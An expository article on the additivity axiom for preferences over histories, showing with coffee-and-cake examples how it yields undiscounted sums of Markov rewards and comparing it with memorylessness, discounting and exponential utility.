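# Additivity of Preferences over Histories and Undiscounted Reward

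## Histories, lotteries and expected utility

Additivity is an axiom about preferences over sequences of events. It belongs to decision theory, the study of what makes choices rational, and its main application so far is in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program (the agent) learns how to act from numerical rewards. People in that field usually score each step of an agent's experience, add up the scores, and prefer a higher expected total. This is convenient, but it relies on a substantial assumption about what the agent, or the person who built it, wants. For example, someone who likes variety will value a third slice of cake less than the first, and a fixed score per slice can't represent that.

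In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) stated the axiom and worked out which preferences satisfy it. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) considered it in a somewhat different setting. Both papers start from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s and apply it to whole courses of experience.

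### Transitions, histories and lotteries

A transition is one step of experience, which Bowling and colleagues define as an observation paired with the action the agent then takes. A history is a finite sequence of transitions.

Take an agent to which only two things can happen. In transition a it sees a cup of coffee and drinks it. In transition b it sees a slice of cake and eats it. Four histories are enough for most purposes: ε, a, b and ab. The first, ε, is the empty history, in which nothing has happened yet, and ab is coffee followed by cake. (Cake followed by coffee, ba, is a different history, and so far nothing forces the agent to like it equally well.)

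A prefix is a history placed before another, and a dot joins the two: a·b = ab, a·ε = a, ε·b = b.

Actions seldom have certain results, so the agent also needs to compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. If A and B are lotteries, pA + (1−p)B is the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The plus sign joins possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities; it does not add histories as if they were numbers. For example, A = ½ε + ½b is a fair coin toss between nothing and cake. Putting a prefix before a lottery means putting it before every history in the lottery, so a·A = ½a + ½ab is coffee for certain, followed by the coin toss. Lotteries can also nest. A fair toss between A and ab is the same lottery as ¼ε + ¼b + ½ab, because only the final probabilities matter, not how many tosses produced them.

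The setup so far covers only the agent's preferences, which determine which histories are desirable. Bowling and colleagues deliberately leave out the environment, which determines which histories are attainable. An environment and a policy (a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far) together produce a lottery over histories, so choosing between policies means choosing between lotteries.

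Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define a transition slightly differently, as a state, an action and the next state. Each transition must start in the state where the previous one ended, so a prefix can only go before a continuation that starts in the prefix's final state. In the coffee-and-cake example any order is possible, so this restriction has no effect.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

A ≽ B means that the agent weakly prefers A to B, that is, it likes A at least as much as B. A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them.

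Suppose the agent ranks the four histories ab ≻ b ≻ a ≻ ε. Would it rather have cake for certain, or a fair coin toss between coffee with cake and nothing at all? The ranking leaves this open, because (as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out) it contains no information about how much better one history is than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore put their conditions on the ranking of lotteries. There are four, and they apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

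- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is some p from 0 to 1 such that pA + (1−p)C ∼ B.

Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It cannot regard them as incomparable. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring coffee to cake, cake to tea and tea to coffee.

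The expected utility result depends most heavily on the independence axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh motivate it with a coin that has landed but that the agent hasn't yet looked at. If the coin shows tails, the agent gets C whichever option it picked. If it shows heads, the agent gets A or B, so it should pick the option that gives the one it prefers. An agent that likes cake better than coffee should therefore prefer "cake on heads, nothing on tails" to "coffee on heads, nothing on tails", however biased the coin is. The argument is persuasive, but Bowling and colleagues recall that many people at first found independence implausible and so doubted the whole theory.

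Continuity means that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B. This rules out an outcome so bad that the agent would refuse even the smallest risk of it to get a better outcome.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a real number to every lottery, with two properties:

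A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B)

u(p₁h₁ + … + pₙhₙ) = p₁u(h₁) + … + pₙu(hₙ)

The first property means that u assigns higher numbers to preferred lotteries. The second means that a lottery's utility is its expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its histories. An agent that obeys the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The agent needn't calculate anything or know about u, which encodes its preferences.

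If u encodes the preferences, then so does v = cu + d for any positive number c and any number d, and no other function does.

### Finding utilities with break-even probabilities

Continuity also supplies a way to measure utility. Take the best and the worst of the four histories, ab and ε, and give them any two numbers in the right order, say u(ab) = 10 and u(ε) = 0. To find u(b), offer the agent a choice between cake for certain and a gamble that yields ab with probability p and ε otherwise. At p = 0.9 it takes the gamble. At p = 0.1 it takes the cake. Somewhere in between it stops caring, and suppose this happens at p = 0.5. Indifference means equal utility, so

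u(b) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If the break-even probability for coffee alone is 0.2, the same calculation gives u(a) = 2. An appendix to the paper by Bowling and colleagues gives an algorithm that uses this method. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best, then approximates each break-even probability by binary search until the error is small enough.

| History | Break-even chance of ab against ε | Utility if u(ε) = 0 and u(ab) = 10 | Utility if u(ε) = 100 and u(ab) = 120 |
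|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| a | 0.2 | 2 | 104 |
| b | 0.5 | 5 | 110 |
| ab | 1 | 10 | 120 |

We can use these numbers to predict choices that the agent has not been asked about. Suppose we offer it either a fair coin toss for coffee or cake, ½a + ½b, or a 40 per cent chance of both and otherwise nothing, 0.4ab + 0.6ε. The expected utilities are 3.5 and 4, so it should take the second. This prediction relies on independence. The agent is indifferent between a and 0.2ab + 0.8ε, and between b and 0.5ab + 0.5ε, so independence lets us substitute these gambles for a and b in the coin toss. The toss becomes 0.35ab + 0.65ε, and the agent is choosing between a 35 and a 40 per cent chance of the same prize. The general proof of the theorem likewise reduces every lottery to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

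A small change to the method handles outcomes outside the original range. Let c be a transition in which the agent spills the coffee over itself, which it likes less than nothing happening, so ε now ranks between c and ab. If the agent is indifferent between ε and a gamble with a one-third chance of ab and a two-thirds chance of c, then 0 = ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × u(c), so u(c) = −5.

The last two columns of the table describe the same agent. Each entry on the right is twice its neighbour plus 100, and both columns give the same choice between any two lotteries. The number 5 therefore has no meaning on its own, and neither does the fact that 5 is half of 10 (110 is not half of 120). Comparisons of differences do have meaning. In both columns the step from ε to b is as large as the step from b to ab, and this can be expressed without utility numbers. Bowling and colleagues note that "A is better than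 B by as much as C is better than D" amounts to an indifference between two coin tosses, ½A + ½D ∼ ½B + ½C.

The empty history ε is a natural zero point for utilities over histories. If u and v = cu + d both assign zero to ε, then d must be zero, so setting u(ε) = 0 leaves only the scale c free. The agent in the table could have utilities 0, 2, 5 and 10, or 0, 20, 50 and 100, but the ratios between them are fixed. With this convention, u(a) measures how much better it is for a to happen than for nothing to happen, which is already close to what people mean by a reward.

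### From whole histories to single steps

The theorem gives one number for each whole history and doesn't constrain how those numbers relate. The agent above has u(a) = 2, u(b) = 5 and u(ab) = 10, so coffee and cake together are worth more to it than the sum of their separate values. A second agent might have 4, 6 and 10, where the parts do add up. A third might have 6, 5 and 4, because it enjoys either one but feels ill when it has cake after coffee. All three satisfy the axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh write that the theory on its own treats each trajectory (their term for a history) as "an entirely independent entity".

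That creates two practical problems. With two possible transitions, there are more than two million histories of up to twenty steps, and each needs its own utility. The agent may also have to remember its whole past to choose well. For example, the third agent can't decide whether to eat a slice of cake without remembering whether it has had coffee.

Reinforcement learning avoids both problems by assigning a number, the reward r(t), to each transition t. It is a Markov reward if it depends only on the current transition and not on what came before. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a Markov reward for each transition, and Markov probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the current state and action. The assumptions about the probabilities and the reward are separate. The third agent's kitchen could have Markov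 probabilities even if the agent's preferences depended on what it drank ten minutes ago.

Many models also include a discount factor γ, usually a number from 0 to 1, which multiplies the utility of everything that follows a transition:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γu(h)

Let coffee have reward r(a) = 4 and cake r(b) = 6. With γ = 1, coffee then cake is worth 4 + 6 = 10, and so is cake then coffee. With γ = 0.9, the first order is worth 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4 and the second 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.6, so the agent prefers to have the cake first. Bowling and colleagues let γ vary from one transition to the next. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh leave γ out of their definition of a Markov decision process because a chance of stopping can have the same effect. If a process ends after each step with probability 0.1, the expected value of later rewards shrinks just as it would with γ = 0.9.

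In 2004 Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that having any goal or purpose amounts to trying to make one quantity as large as possible on average, namely the running total of "a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and a scalar is a single number. Bowling and colleagues observe that if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy defined it, then the hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

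The hypothesis is loosely worded, though, and on one reading it is trivially true. We can define the reward for a step as the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far, u(h·t) − u(h). For the first agent, coffee at the start earns 2 and cake after coffee earns 10 − 2 = 8, so the total is 10, the utility of the whole history. This works for every agent that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But cake eaten first earns 5 rather than 8, so the reward isn't Markov, and Bowling and colleagues point out that computing it may take a complete memory of the past. Specifying this reward is as hard as specifying utilities for the two million histories.

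Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that preferences satisfying the four axioms have a utility that is the sum of one fixed number per transition, with every step given weight one, exactly when they also satisfy additivity. Additivity means that replacing one prefix with another, in two equally probable parts of the two lotteries being compared, never changes which lottery the agent prefers. Of the three agents above, only the second, with 4, 6 and 10, can satisfy additivity.

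## The proof that additivity gives every reward the weight one

Additivity compares an agent's choices across different pasts. In the notation of Bowling and colleagues, an agent's preferences are additive if, for all prefixes h₁ and h₂, all lotteries A, B, C and D, and every p from 0 to 1,

p(h₁·A) + (1−p)C ≽ p(h₁·B) + (1−p)D

if and only if

p(h₂·A) + (1−p)C ≽ p(h₂·B) + (1−p)D.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add the condition that both prefixes end in the same state and that A and B start in that state. Otherwise the two versions are the same.

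### Reading the axiom

An agent chooses between two bets on a coin that lands heads with probability p. If the coin lands heads, the agent goes through h₁ under either bet, then continues with A under the first bet or B under the second. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets C under the first bet or D under the second. Additivity requires the agent to make the same choice if h₂ replaces h₁ in both bets.

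The agent with u(a) = 2, u(b) = 5 and u(ab) = 10, which especially likes cake after coffee, breaks this rule when heads has probability ¼. The first bet gives cake on heads and nothing on tails, which is worth ¼ × 5 = 1.25. The second gives nothing on heads and coffee on tails, which is worth ¾ × 2 = 1.5, so the agent takes the second bet. If a coffee is added at the start of the heads branch in both bets, the first gives coffee and then cake on heads and nothing on tails, which is worth ¼ × 10 = 2.5. The second gives coffee either way, which is worth 2. The agent switches to the first bet, although both bets gained the same coffee with the same probability.

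The tails branch is what separates additivity from weaker conditions. If C = D, independence lets us drop it, and all that remains is that h₁·A ≽ h₁·B exactly when h₂·A ≽ h₂·B. With h₁ = ε this is memorylessness, the requirement that the past never changes how the agent ranks continuations. The coffee-and-cake agent might well meet that requirement, since it likes cake better than nothing both before and after coffee. When C and D differ, the tails branch works as a yardstick for how much the agent prefers A to B. In terms of utility, it weakly prefers the first bet exactly when

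p[u(h₁·A) − u(h₁·B)] ≥ (1−p)[u(D) − u(C)].

The prefix appears only on the left. If two prefixes gave different values for the bracket on the left, we could pick C, D and p so that the threshold fell between those values, and changing the prefix would flip the ranking. In the example, cake adds 5 at the start and 8 after coffee, and the tails branch sets the threshold at 6. So for an agent that obeys the vNM axioms, additivity holds exactly when u(h·A) − u(h·B) is the same for every prefix h.

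Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh concede that their axiom is "somewhat difficult to interpret" and suggest judging it by a consequence. If some parts of a history are fixed, an additive agent can ignore them and optimise each remaining part separately. This consequence may be easier to check for a given task, but they warn that it doesn't guarantee additivity.

The proof also derives a rule for joining histories. If beginning A is at least as good as beginning B, and ending C is at least as good as ending D, then A followed by C is at least as good as B followed by D. Memorylessness doesn't guarantee this. Suppose coffee is worth 2 but halves the value of whatever follows, while tea is worth 1.8 and doesn't affect what follows. If cake is worth 1, the agent prefers coffee to tea but prefers tea followed by cake (2.8) to coffee followed by cake (2.5).

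### From the axiom to a sum

The theorem of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh is that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy the vNM axioms and additivity if and only if there is a reward function r such that

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h)

define a utility function for those preferences. They call the combined set the VNM+ axioms. The harder direction starts from the axioms, and it takes a single well-chosen substitution.

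1. By the vNM theorem the preferences have a utility function. Choose one with u(ε) = 0, and define r(t) = u(t), the utility of the history that consists of t alone.
2. For any lotteries A and B, ½A + ½B ∼ ½B + ½A. This is trivial, because both sides are the same lottery.
3. Putting the empty history in front of a lottery changes nothing, so we can rewrite this as ½(ε·A) + ½B ∼ ½(ε·B) + ½A. It now has the form that appears in the axiom, with h₁ = ε, p = ½, C = B and D = A.
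4. Replace the prefix ε with any transition t. Additivity gives ½(t·A) + ½B ∼ ½(t·B) + ½A. (The axiom is about weak preference, so we apply it once in each direction.)
5. Let B be the empty history. Then ½(t·A) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½A.
6. Indifferent lotteries have equal utility, so ½u(t·A) + ½ × 0 = ½r(t) + ½u(A). Doubling both sides gives u(t·A) = r(t) + u(A).

Now take any history t₁t₂…tₙ. Step 6 removes its first transition: u(t₁t₂…tₙ) = r(t₁) + u(t₂…tₙ). Repeating this n times leaves only the empty history, with utility zero, so

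u(t₁t₂…tₙ) = r(t₁) + r(t₂) + … + r(tₙ).

Every reward has weight one, wherever it comes in the sequence. The utility of a lottery is the expected value of this sum.

Step 4 eliminates discounting. The agent faces two equally likely continuations, A and B, and has to live through t before one of them. Additivity makes it indifferent about which one. Bowling and colleagues stress that this is a strong condition, since it holds even if the agent likes one continuation far more than the other. An agent that discounted the future would prefer to delay the worse one.

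Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give a slightly longer proof. They first use memorylessness to show that u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) is a positive multiplier. Then they make the same substitution with a single history in place of A, which gives m(t)u(h) = u(h) and hence m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) isn't zero. If u(h) is zero for every continuation h that can follow t, the multiplier has no effect, so they set it to one. Steps 1 to 6 need neither the multiplier nor this special case.

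Those steps also use very little of the axiom, just one probability and one pair of prefixes at a time. It follows that, given the vNM axioms, the whole of additivity is equivalent to the indifference ½(t·h) + ½ε ∼ ½t + ½h for every transition t and history h. In an appendix Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh offer another substitute, which they credit to a 1976 chapter by Richard Meyer:

½(h₁·h₃) + ½(h₂·h₄) ∼ ½(h₁·h₄) + ½(h₂·h₃).

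The proof combines this with memorylessness. But additivity becomes the indifference just mentioned when h₂ and h₄ are both empty, so memorylessness seems redundant there.

Continuity is also not needed for the weights to be one, which follows from additivity. It ensures that each reward is a single number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity and allows utilities that are lists of numbers. The agent compares two lists by their first entries and looks at the second entries only to break a tie, and so on down the list. An example is an agent that won't trade any amount of safety for comfort. The paper assumes temporal γ-indifference with one constant γ, and when γ = 1 that axiom is the indifference in step 4. The result is again u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h), except that each reward is now a list, added entry by entry.

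### From a sum to the axiom

The other direction is short. Suppose that the agent maximises the expected value of a plain sum of rewards. The vNM theorem guarantees that its preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms, so only additivity is left to check. Putting h in front of a lottery adds u(h) to the utility of every history in it, so u(h·A) = u(h) + u(A). The difference in utility between the two bets is therefore

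p[u(h) + u(A)] + (1−p)u(C) − p[u(h) + u(B)] − (1−p)u(D)

= p[u(A) − u(B)] + (1−p)[u(C) − u(D)].

The prefix contributes p × u(h) to both bets, so it cancels, and exchanging it for another cannot change which bet is better. The axiom covers only equally probable parts because the prefix would not cancel otherwise. If it appeared with probability ½ in one bet and ¼ in the other, replacing it with a more pleasant one would improve the first bet more, and even an agent that adds rewards without discounting could reverse its preference.

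### Which rewards describe the same agent

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, and no other change to the rewards does. Suppose two reward functions describe the same preferences, and call their sums over a history u and v. Both sums are zero for the empty history, so v = cu for some positive c. Applying this to a history of one transition shows that each reward in the second function is c times its counterpart in the first.

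Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but adding a constant to every reward can, because it adds that constant to a history's utility once for each step. Suppose coffee has reward 2 and a slice of cake has reward 1, so the agent is indifferent between one coffee and two slices of cake. If we add 1 to each reward, the coffee is worth 3 and the two slices are worth 4, so the agent now prefers the cake. The change can also reverse a task. A robot that loses 1 for each step it spends in a maze will look for the exit. If we add 2 to each reward, the robot gains 1 per step and will stay inside for as long as possible.

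If all the available histories have the same length, as in a game with a fixed number of moves, the constant raises every total by the same amount and so does not change the ranking of the histories.

It follows that the sign of a reward has a meaning: it is positive exactly when the agent prefers the transition to nothing happening.

Additivity also lets us specify preferences with far fewer numbers. With two possible transitions, two numbers are enough for every history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that the agent's preferences over lotteries that begin in one state determine the utility of every history that begins in a state reachable from it. To find the utility of such a history h, we choose a path h′ from the original state to the first state of h and compute u(h′·h) − u(h′).

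### A test with coffee and cake

Suppose coffee (a) has a reward of 2 and cake (b) has a reward of 1, and the agent compares two fair coin tosses. The first, ½(ab) + ½ε, gives coffee and then cake on heads, and nothing on tails. The second, ½a + ½b, gives coffee on heads and cake on tails. Both give the agent a half chance of coffee and a half chance of cake, and they differ only in whether the two come together. If rewards are added without discounting, the first is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 and the second is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5, so the agent is indifferent, as step 5 requires.

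Now suppose that coffee halves the value of what follows. Coffee and cake together are then worth 2 + ½ × 1 = 2.5. The first toss is therefore worth only 1.25, and the agent strictly prefers the second. The same test gives the following results for the three agents from the previous section.

| Agent | u(a) | u(b) | u(ab) | Together: ½(ab) + ½ε | Apart: ½a + ½b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake more after coffee | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3.5 |
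| Values simply add up | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Feels ill after both | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Plain sum of rewards 2 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Coffee halves what follows | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

An agent is additive only if the indifference holds for every transition and every history that can follow it. Passing this one test isn't enough, because the agent might treat ab as a sum and still value cake less after the second slice.

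There is a quicker test for agents that are already known to have fixed rewards and discounts. Bowling and colleagues include it in their algorithm for constructing a reward function, where they compute the discount factor of a transition as

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

If two coffees are worth twice as much as one, γ(a) = 1. For the agent whose enjoyment halves after coffee, two coffees are worth 2 + ½ × 2 = 3, and the formula correctly gives 3/2 − 1 = 0.5. But the test can mislead if the agent isn't of this kind. If someone values one slice of cake at 5 and two at 8, the formula gives a discount factor of 0.6, even if cake reduces only their enjoyment of more cake. The formula is also undefined when u(t) = 0, because it divides by u(t).

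### Unequal lengths and the empty history

The proof swaps the empty prefix for a prefix of one step, so the result may depend on comparing prefixes of different lengths, or on including the empty history in particular. Neither paper works through the alternatives, but the algebra is short because additivity means that u(h·A) − u(h·B) is the same for every prefix h that the axiom lets us exchange.

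Suppose first that the axiom let us exchange only prefixes of equal length. Constant discounting would then satisfy it. After any prefix h of n steps, a discount factor of γ multiplies the utility of the continuation by γⁿ, so u(h·A) − u(h·B) = γⁿ[u(A) − u(B)]. This difference depends on the length of the prefix but not on what happened in it. With γ = 0.9, for example, a slice of cake adds 0.9 whether it follows a coffee or another slice of cake.

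The restricted axiom allows much more than constant discounting. Each position in the sequence can have its own list of rewards, so that coffee is worth 2 as the first step, 7 as the second and nothing as the third. The restricted axiom rules out only an effect of earlier events on later values. Comparing prefixes of different lengths also rules out an effect of position.

Now allow prefixes of any length except zero. This is nearly the full axiom, but the first step can still count double:

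u(t₁t₂…tₙ) = 2r(t₁) + r(t₂) + … + r(tₙ).

The extra weight applies only to the first transition, so every continuation of a non-empty prefix h adds its plain sum, and u(h·A) − u(h·B) is the same for all such h. With rewards of 2 for coffee (a) and 1 for cake (b), this agent values coffee then cake at 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 and cake then coffee at 2 × 1 + 2 = 4. It therefore strictly prefers to start with coffee, but it is indifferent between the two orders after any earlier transition. No reward function with plain sums describes this agent, because u(a) + u(b) = 4 + 2 = 6, while u(ab) = 5. Requiring additivity for the empty prefix too rules the agent out, because it links what the agent wants at the start to what it will want later.

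The proof also needs the empty history as one of the outcomes that the agent can compare. If we allow every prefix but ask the agent only about histories with at least one step, the *last* step can have its own reward. For example, an agent could count the final transition double. Then coffee then cake is worth 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and cake then coffee is worth 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and any prefix adds the same amount to both. We couldn't carry out step 5 of the proof for this agent, since that step needs a comparison with the empty history.

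| Prefixes that may be exchanged | Is ε an outcome? | Utility of t₁t₂…tₙ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length only | Yes | r₁(t₁) + r₂(t₂) + … + rₙ(tₙ) |
| Any length except zero | Yes | f(t₁) + r(t₂) + … + r(tₙ) |
| Any length | No | r(t₁) + … + r(tₙ₋₁) + g(tₙ) |
| Any length | Yes | r(t₁) + r(t₂) + … + r(tₙ) |

Here f and g are separate reward functions for the first and last steps, and the functions r₁, r₂, and so on can all differ. The theorem needs both the empty prefix and the empty outcome.

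Bowling and colleagues mention an empty history, but their formula for the set of all finite histories starts at length one. Taken literally, the formula leaves out the empty history ε, and the agent that counts the first step double would then be a counterexample to their theorem about additivity. This is almost certainly a slip, because their proofs use ε freely, and their later formula for the histories that an agent's designer observes starts at length zero.

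### When histories start in different states

In the version with states there is an empty history for each state s, written ε_s, in which the agent is in s and nothing happens. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh refer to all of these together as the empty trajectory and assign it utility zero. This looks like mere notation, but the theorem depends on it. (They don't discuss the point. It comes from checking their axiom against their formula.)

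An agent that can start in a kitchen or on a balcony might value every history as the sum of its rewards, plus 3 if the history began on the balcony. These preferences satisfy additivity because the axiom only involves comparing continuations A and B that start in the same state, and the bonus cancels in every such comparison. If a prefix comes before them, it determines where the whole history began, so the bonus is the same whether A or B follows. If the prefix is empty, A and B get the same bonus because they start in the same state.

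Yet no reward function describes this agent. It prefers being on the balcony with nothing happening to being in the kitchen with nothing happening, and both histories contain no transitions, so any sum of rewards gives them zero. If we repeat the proof without merging the empty histories, step 6 becomes

u(t·h) = u(t) + u(h) − u(ε_s),

where s is the state in which t ends. Repeated use of this equation shows that utility is a sum of rewards plus an offset u(ε_s) for the state where the history starts. Nothing else gets through. Treating all the empty histories as one outcome then makes every offset equal, and the convention u(ε) = 0 makes them all zero.

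So merging the empty histories means assuming that the agent doesn't care where it is if nothing is going to happen. In many applications this assumption is harmless. If every lottery on offer starts in the same state, the offset is a constant and never affects a choice. If the starting states differ and the agent does care about them, we can add a common starting point with an initial transition into each state, and assign the reward to that transition. Shakerinava and colleagues avoid the issue in their later paper by defining outcomes as sequences of events, with a single empty sequence.

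### The gap in a published proof

Bowling and colleagues state the theorem differently, saying that for preferences that satisfy the vNM axioms, additivity holds exactly when temporal γ-indifference holds with γ(t) = 1 for every transition. The statement is correct, but their proof, in both the preprint and the conference version, doesn't establish that additivity implies temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1.

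They replace one prefix with ε and set C = D, which yields memorylessness. They end the proof by citing their earlier result that memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference. But that result supplies only some non-negative number γ(t) for each transition, and the argument never shows that γ(t) = 1. The agent whose enjoyment halves after coffee is memoryless, with γ(a) = ½, so memorylessness alone can't give the conclusion. Setting C = D discards the measure of a preference's strength. Setting C = B and D = A instead, as in steps 3 and 4 above, repairs the proof because it immediately gives temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1. The 2022 proof already contains this substitution.

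Their argument in the opposite direction is sound for prefixes of one step, and it has the attraction of working with lotteries alone, without utility numbers. Take p = ½ for simplicity. Suppose the agent weakly prefers ½(t·A) + ½C to ½(t·B) + ½D, and we want to replace t with another transition t′. Choose any lottery X and mix t′·X into both sides so that it makes up a third of each. By independence the ranking survives:

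⅓(t·A) + ⅓C + ⅓(t′·X) ≽ ⅓(t·B) + ⅓D + ⅓(t′·X).

Temporal γ-indifference with γ = 1 implies that the agent doesn't mind if two equally likely parts of a lottery exchange their first transitions. So we can exchange t and t′ on each side:

⅓(t′·A) + ⅓C + ⅓(t·X) ≽ ⅓(t′·B) + ⅓D + ⅓(t·X).

Both sides now contain ⅓(t·X), and independence lets us remove it, which leaves the original comparison with t′ in place of t.

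The printed argument handles only single transitions, but the axiom covers prefixes of every length, including zero. To include the empty prefix, we mix in X itself rather than t′·X. The same exchange then moves t from A to X on one side and from B to X on the other, so the agent ranks A and B the same way with t in front of them as without it. A longer prefix is a transition followed by a shorter prefix, so we can remove its transitions one at a time until none is left. Every prefix therefore gives the same ranking as the empty one, so any two prefixes give the same ranking.

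## Proofs from other axioms: discounts, multipliers and potentials

An agent's preferences can be memoryless without being additive. Memorylessness requires only that, for every prefix h, A ≽ B exactly when h·A ≽ h·B. The past may therefore change how strongly the agent prefers one continuation to another, but not which one it prefers.

### A reward and a multiplier for each transition

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that preferences satisfy the vNM axioms and memorylessness if and only if they have a utility function with

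u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h),

where the multiplier m(t) is a positive number. The proof rests on the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: two utility functions that encode the same preferences can differ only by a positive factor and a constant (a positive affine transformation).

1. Choose a utility function u with u(ε) = 0. Fix a transition t and define v(A) = u(t·A), the utility of living through t and then A.
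2. Putting t before a lottery puts it before every history in the lottery, so v(pA + (1−p)B) = pv(A) + (1−p)v(B). Like u, v is an expected utility.
3. By definition, v(A) ≥ v(B) exactly when t·A ≽ t·B. By memorylessness, this happens exactly when A ≽ B. So u and v encode the same preferences.
4. By uniqueness, v(A) = m(t)u(A) + r(t) for some positive number m(t) and some number r(t).
5. Setting A = ε gives r(t) = u(t), so the constant is the utility of t alone.

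Conversely, if the formula holds, putting the same transition in front of two lotteries multiplies both utilities by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so their order does not change. A longer prefix can be added one transition at a time, so it also preserves the order.

Applying the formula three times gives

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃).

The weight on each reward is the product of the multipliers of all the earlier steps. Additivity makes every multiplier one.

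We can test whether the three agents from the first section could be memoryless by solving u(ab) = r(a) + m(a)r(b) for m(a). The agent that values coffee at 2, cake at 5 and both at 10 has m(a) = (10 − 2)/5 = 1.6, so it could be memoryless even though it isn't additive. The agent with values 4, 6 and 10 has m(a) = 1. The agent that feels ill after having both, with values 6, 5 and 4, has m(a) = −0.4. A memoryless agent can't have a negative multiplier, and this agent breaks the axiom because it prefers cake to nothing at first but not after coffee.

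Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a process with a reward and a multiplier on each transition an affine-reward Markov decision process. Such a process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided the expected utilities exist. Suppose history h has already occurred and f follows it. The total utility is u(h) + m(h)u(f), where m(h) is the product of the multipliers in h. The agent can no longer change u(h) or m(h), and m(h) is positive, so it should maximise the expected value of u(f). When the probabilities are Markov, the best way to do that depends only on the current state.

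So the usual practical reason for wanting Markov rewards, that the agent needn't remember its past, doesn't require additivity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh leave finding important tasks with memoryless but non-additive preferences to future work. Tasks that involve risk aversion are one candidate.

### Exponential utility

Give each transition a score s(t), and let R be the sum of the scores in a history. An agent with exponential utility has

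u(h) = 1 − exp(−λR),

where λ is a positive number that measures how much it dislikes risk. Utility rises with R, so the agent ranks histories that are certain to happen exactly as the sum ranks them. It is also memoryless. Putting t in front of h adds s(t) to the sum, and therefore

u(t·h) = 1 − exp(−λs(t)) × exp(−λR)

= [1 − exp(−λs(t))] + exp(−λs(t))u(h).

The first bracket is the reward, and the multiplier is m(t) = exp(−λs(t)). The multiplier is below one for steps with a positive score and above one for steps with a negative score.

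This agent isn't additive. For example, let λ = ln 2, so that u = 1 − (½)ᴿ, and let t be a step with score 1. Then u(t) = ½ and u(tt) = ¾. An additive agent must be indifferent between t for certain and a fair coin toss between tt and ε, because both give one t on average. The exponential agent values t at ½ and the toss at ½ × ¾ = ⅜, so it strictly prefers t.

A researcher who asked this agent only about histories that are certain to happen could not tell it apart from an agent that maximises the expected sum. Its answers would fit plain addition, and the scores would look undiscounted because coffee then cake always ties with cake then coffee. The multipliers here come from the agent's attitude to risk, and only questions about lotteries reveal them.

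The effect can be large when the stakes are high. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (Liu and Koenig, 2005) compares a half chance of $10 million, and otherwise nothing, with $4.5 million for certain. Many people would take the certain amount, although its expected value is half a million dollars lower. With the utility function −0.9999997ʷ for w dollars, which is exponential utility apart from a constant, the gamble has an expected utility of −0.525 and the certain amount has a utility of −0.260. A planner that maximised expected money would choose the gamble.

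Discounting the scores before applying the exponential breaks memorylessness. Suppose u is still 1 − (½)ᴿ, but each step halves the scores that come after it. The agent can choose a certain score of 1 or a fair toss between 0 and 4. If the choice comes immediately, the certain score is worth 0.5 and the toss about 0.47, so the agent takes the certain score. If one uneventful step with score zero comes first, the options shrink to a certain ½ and a toss between 0 and 2. These are worth about 0.29 and 0.375, so the agent takes the toss. It switches because discounting reduces the later stakes, and it is less cautious when the stakes are smaller.

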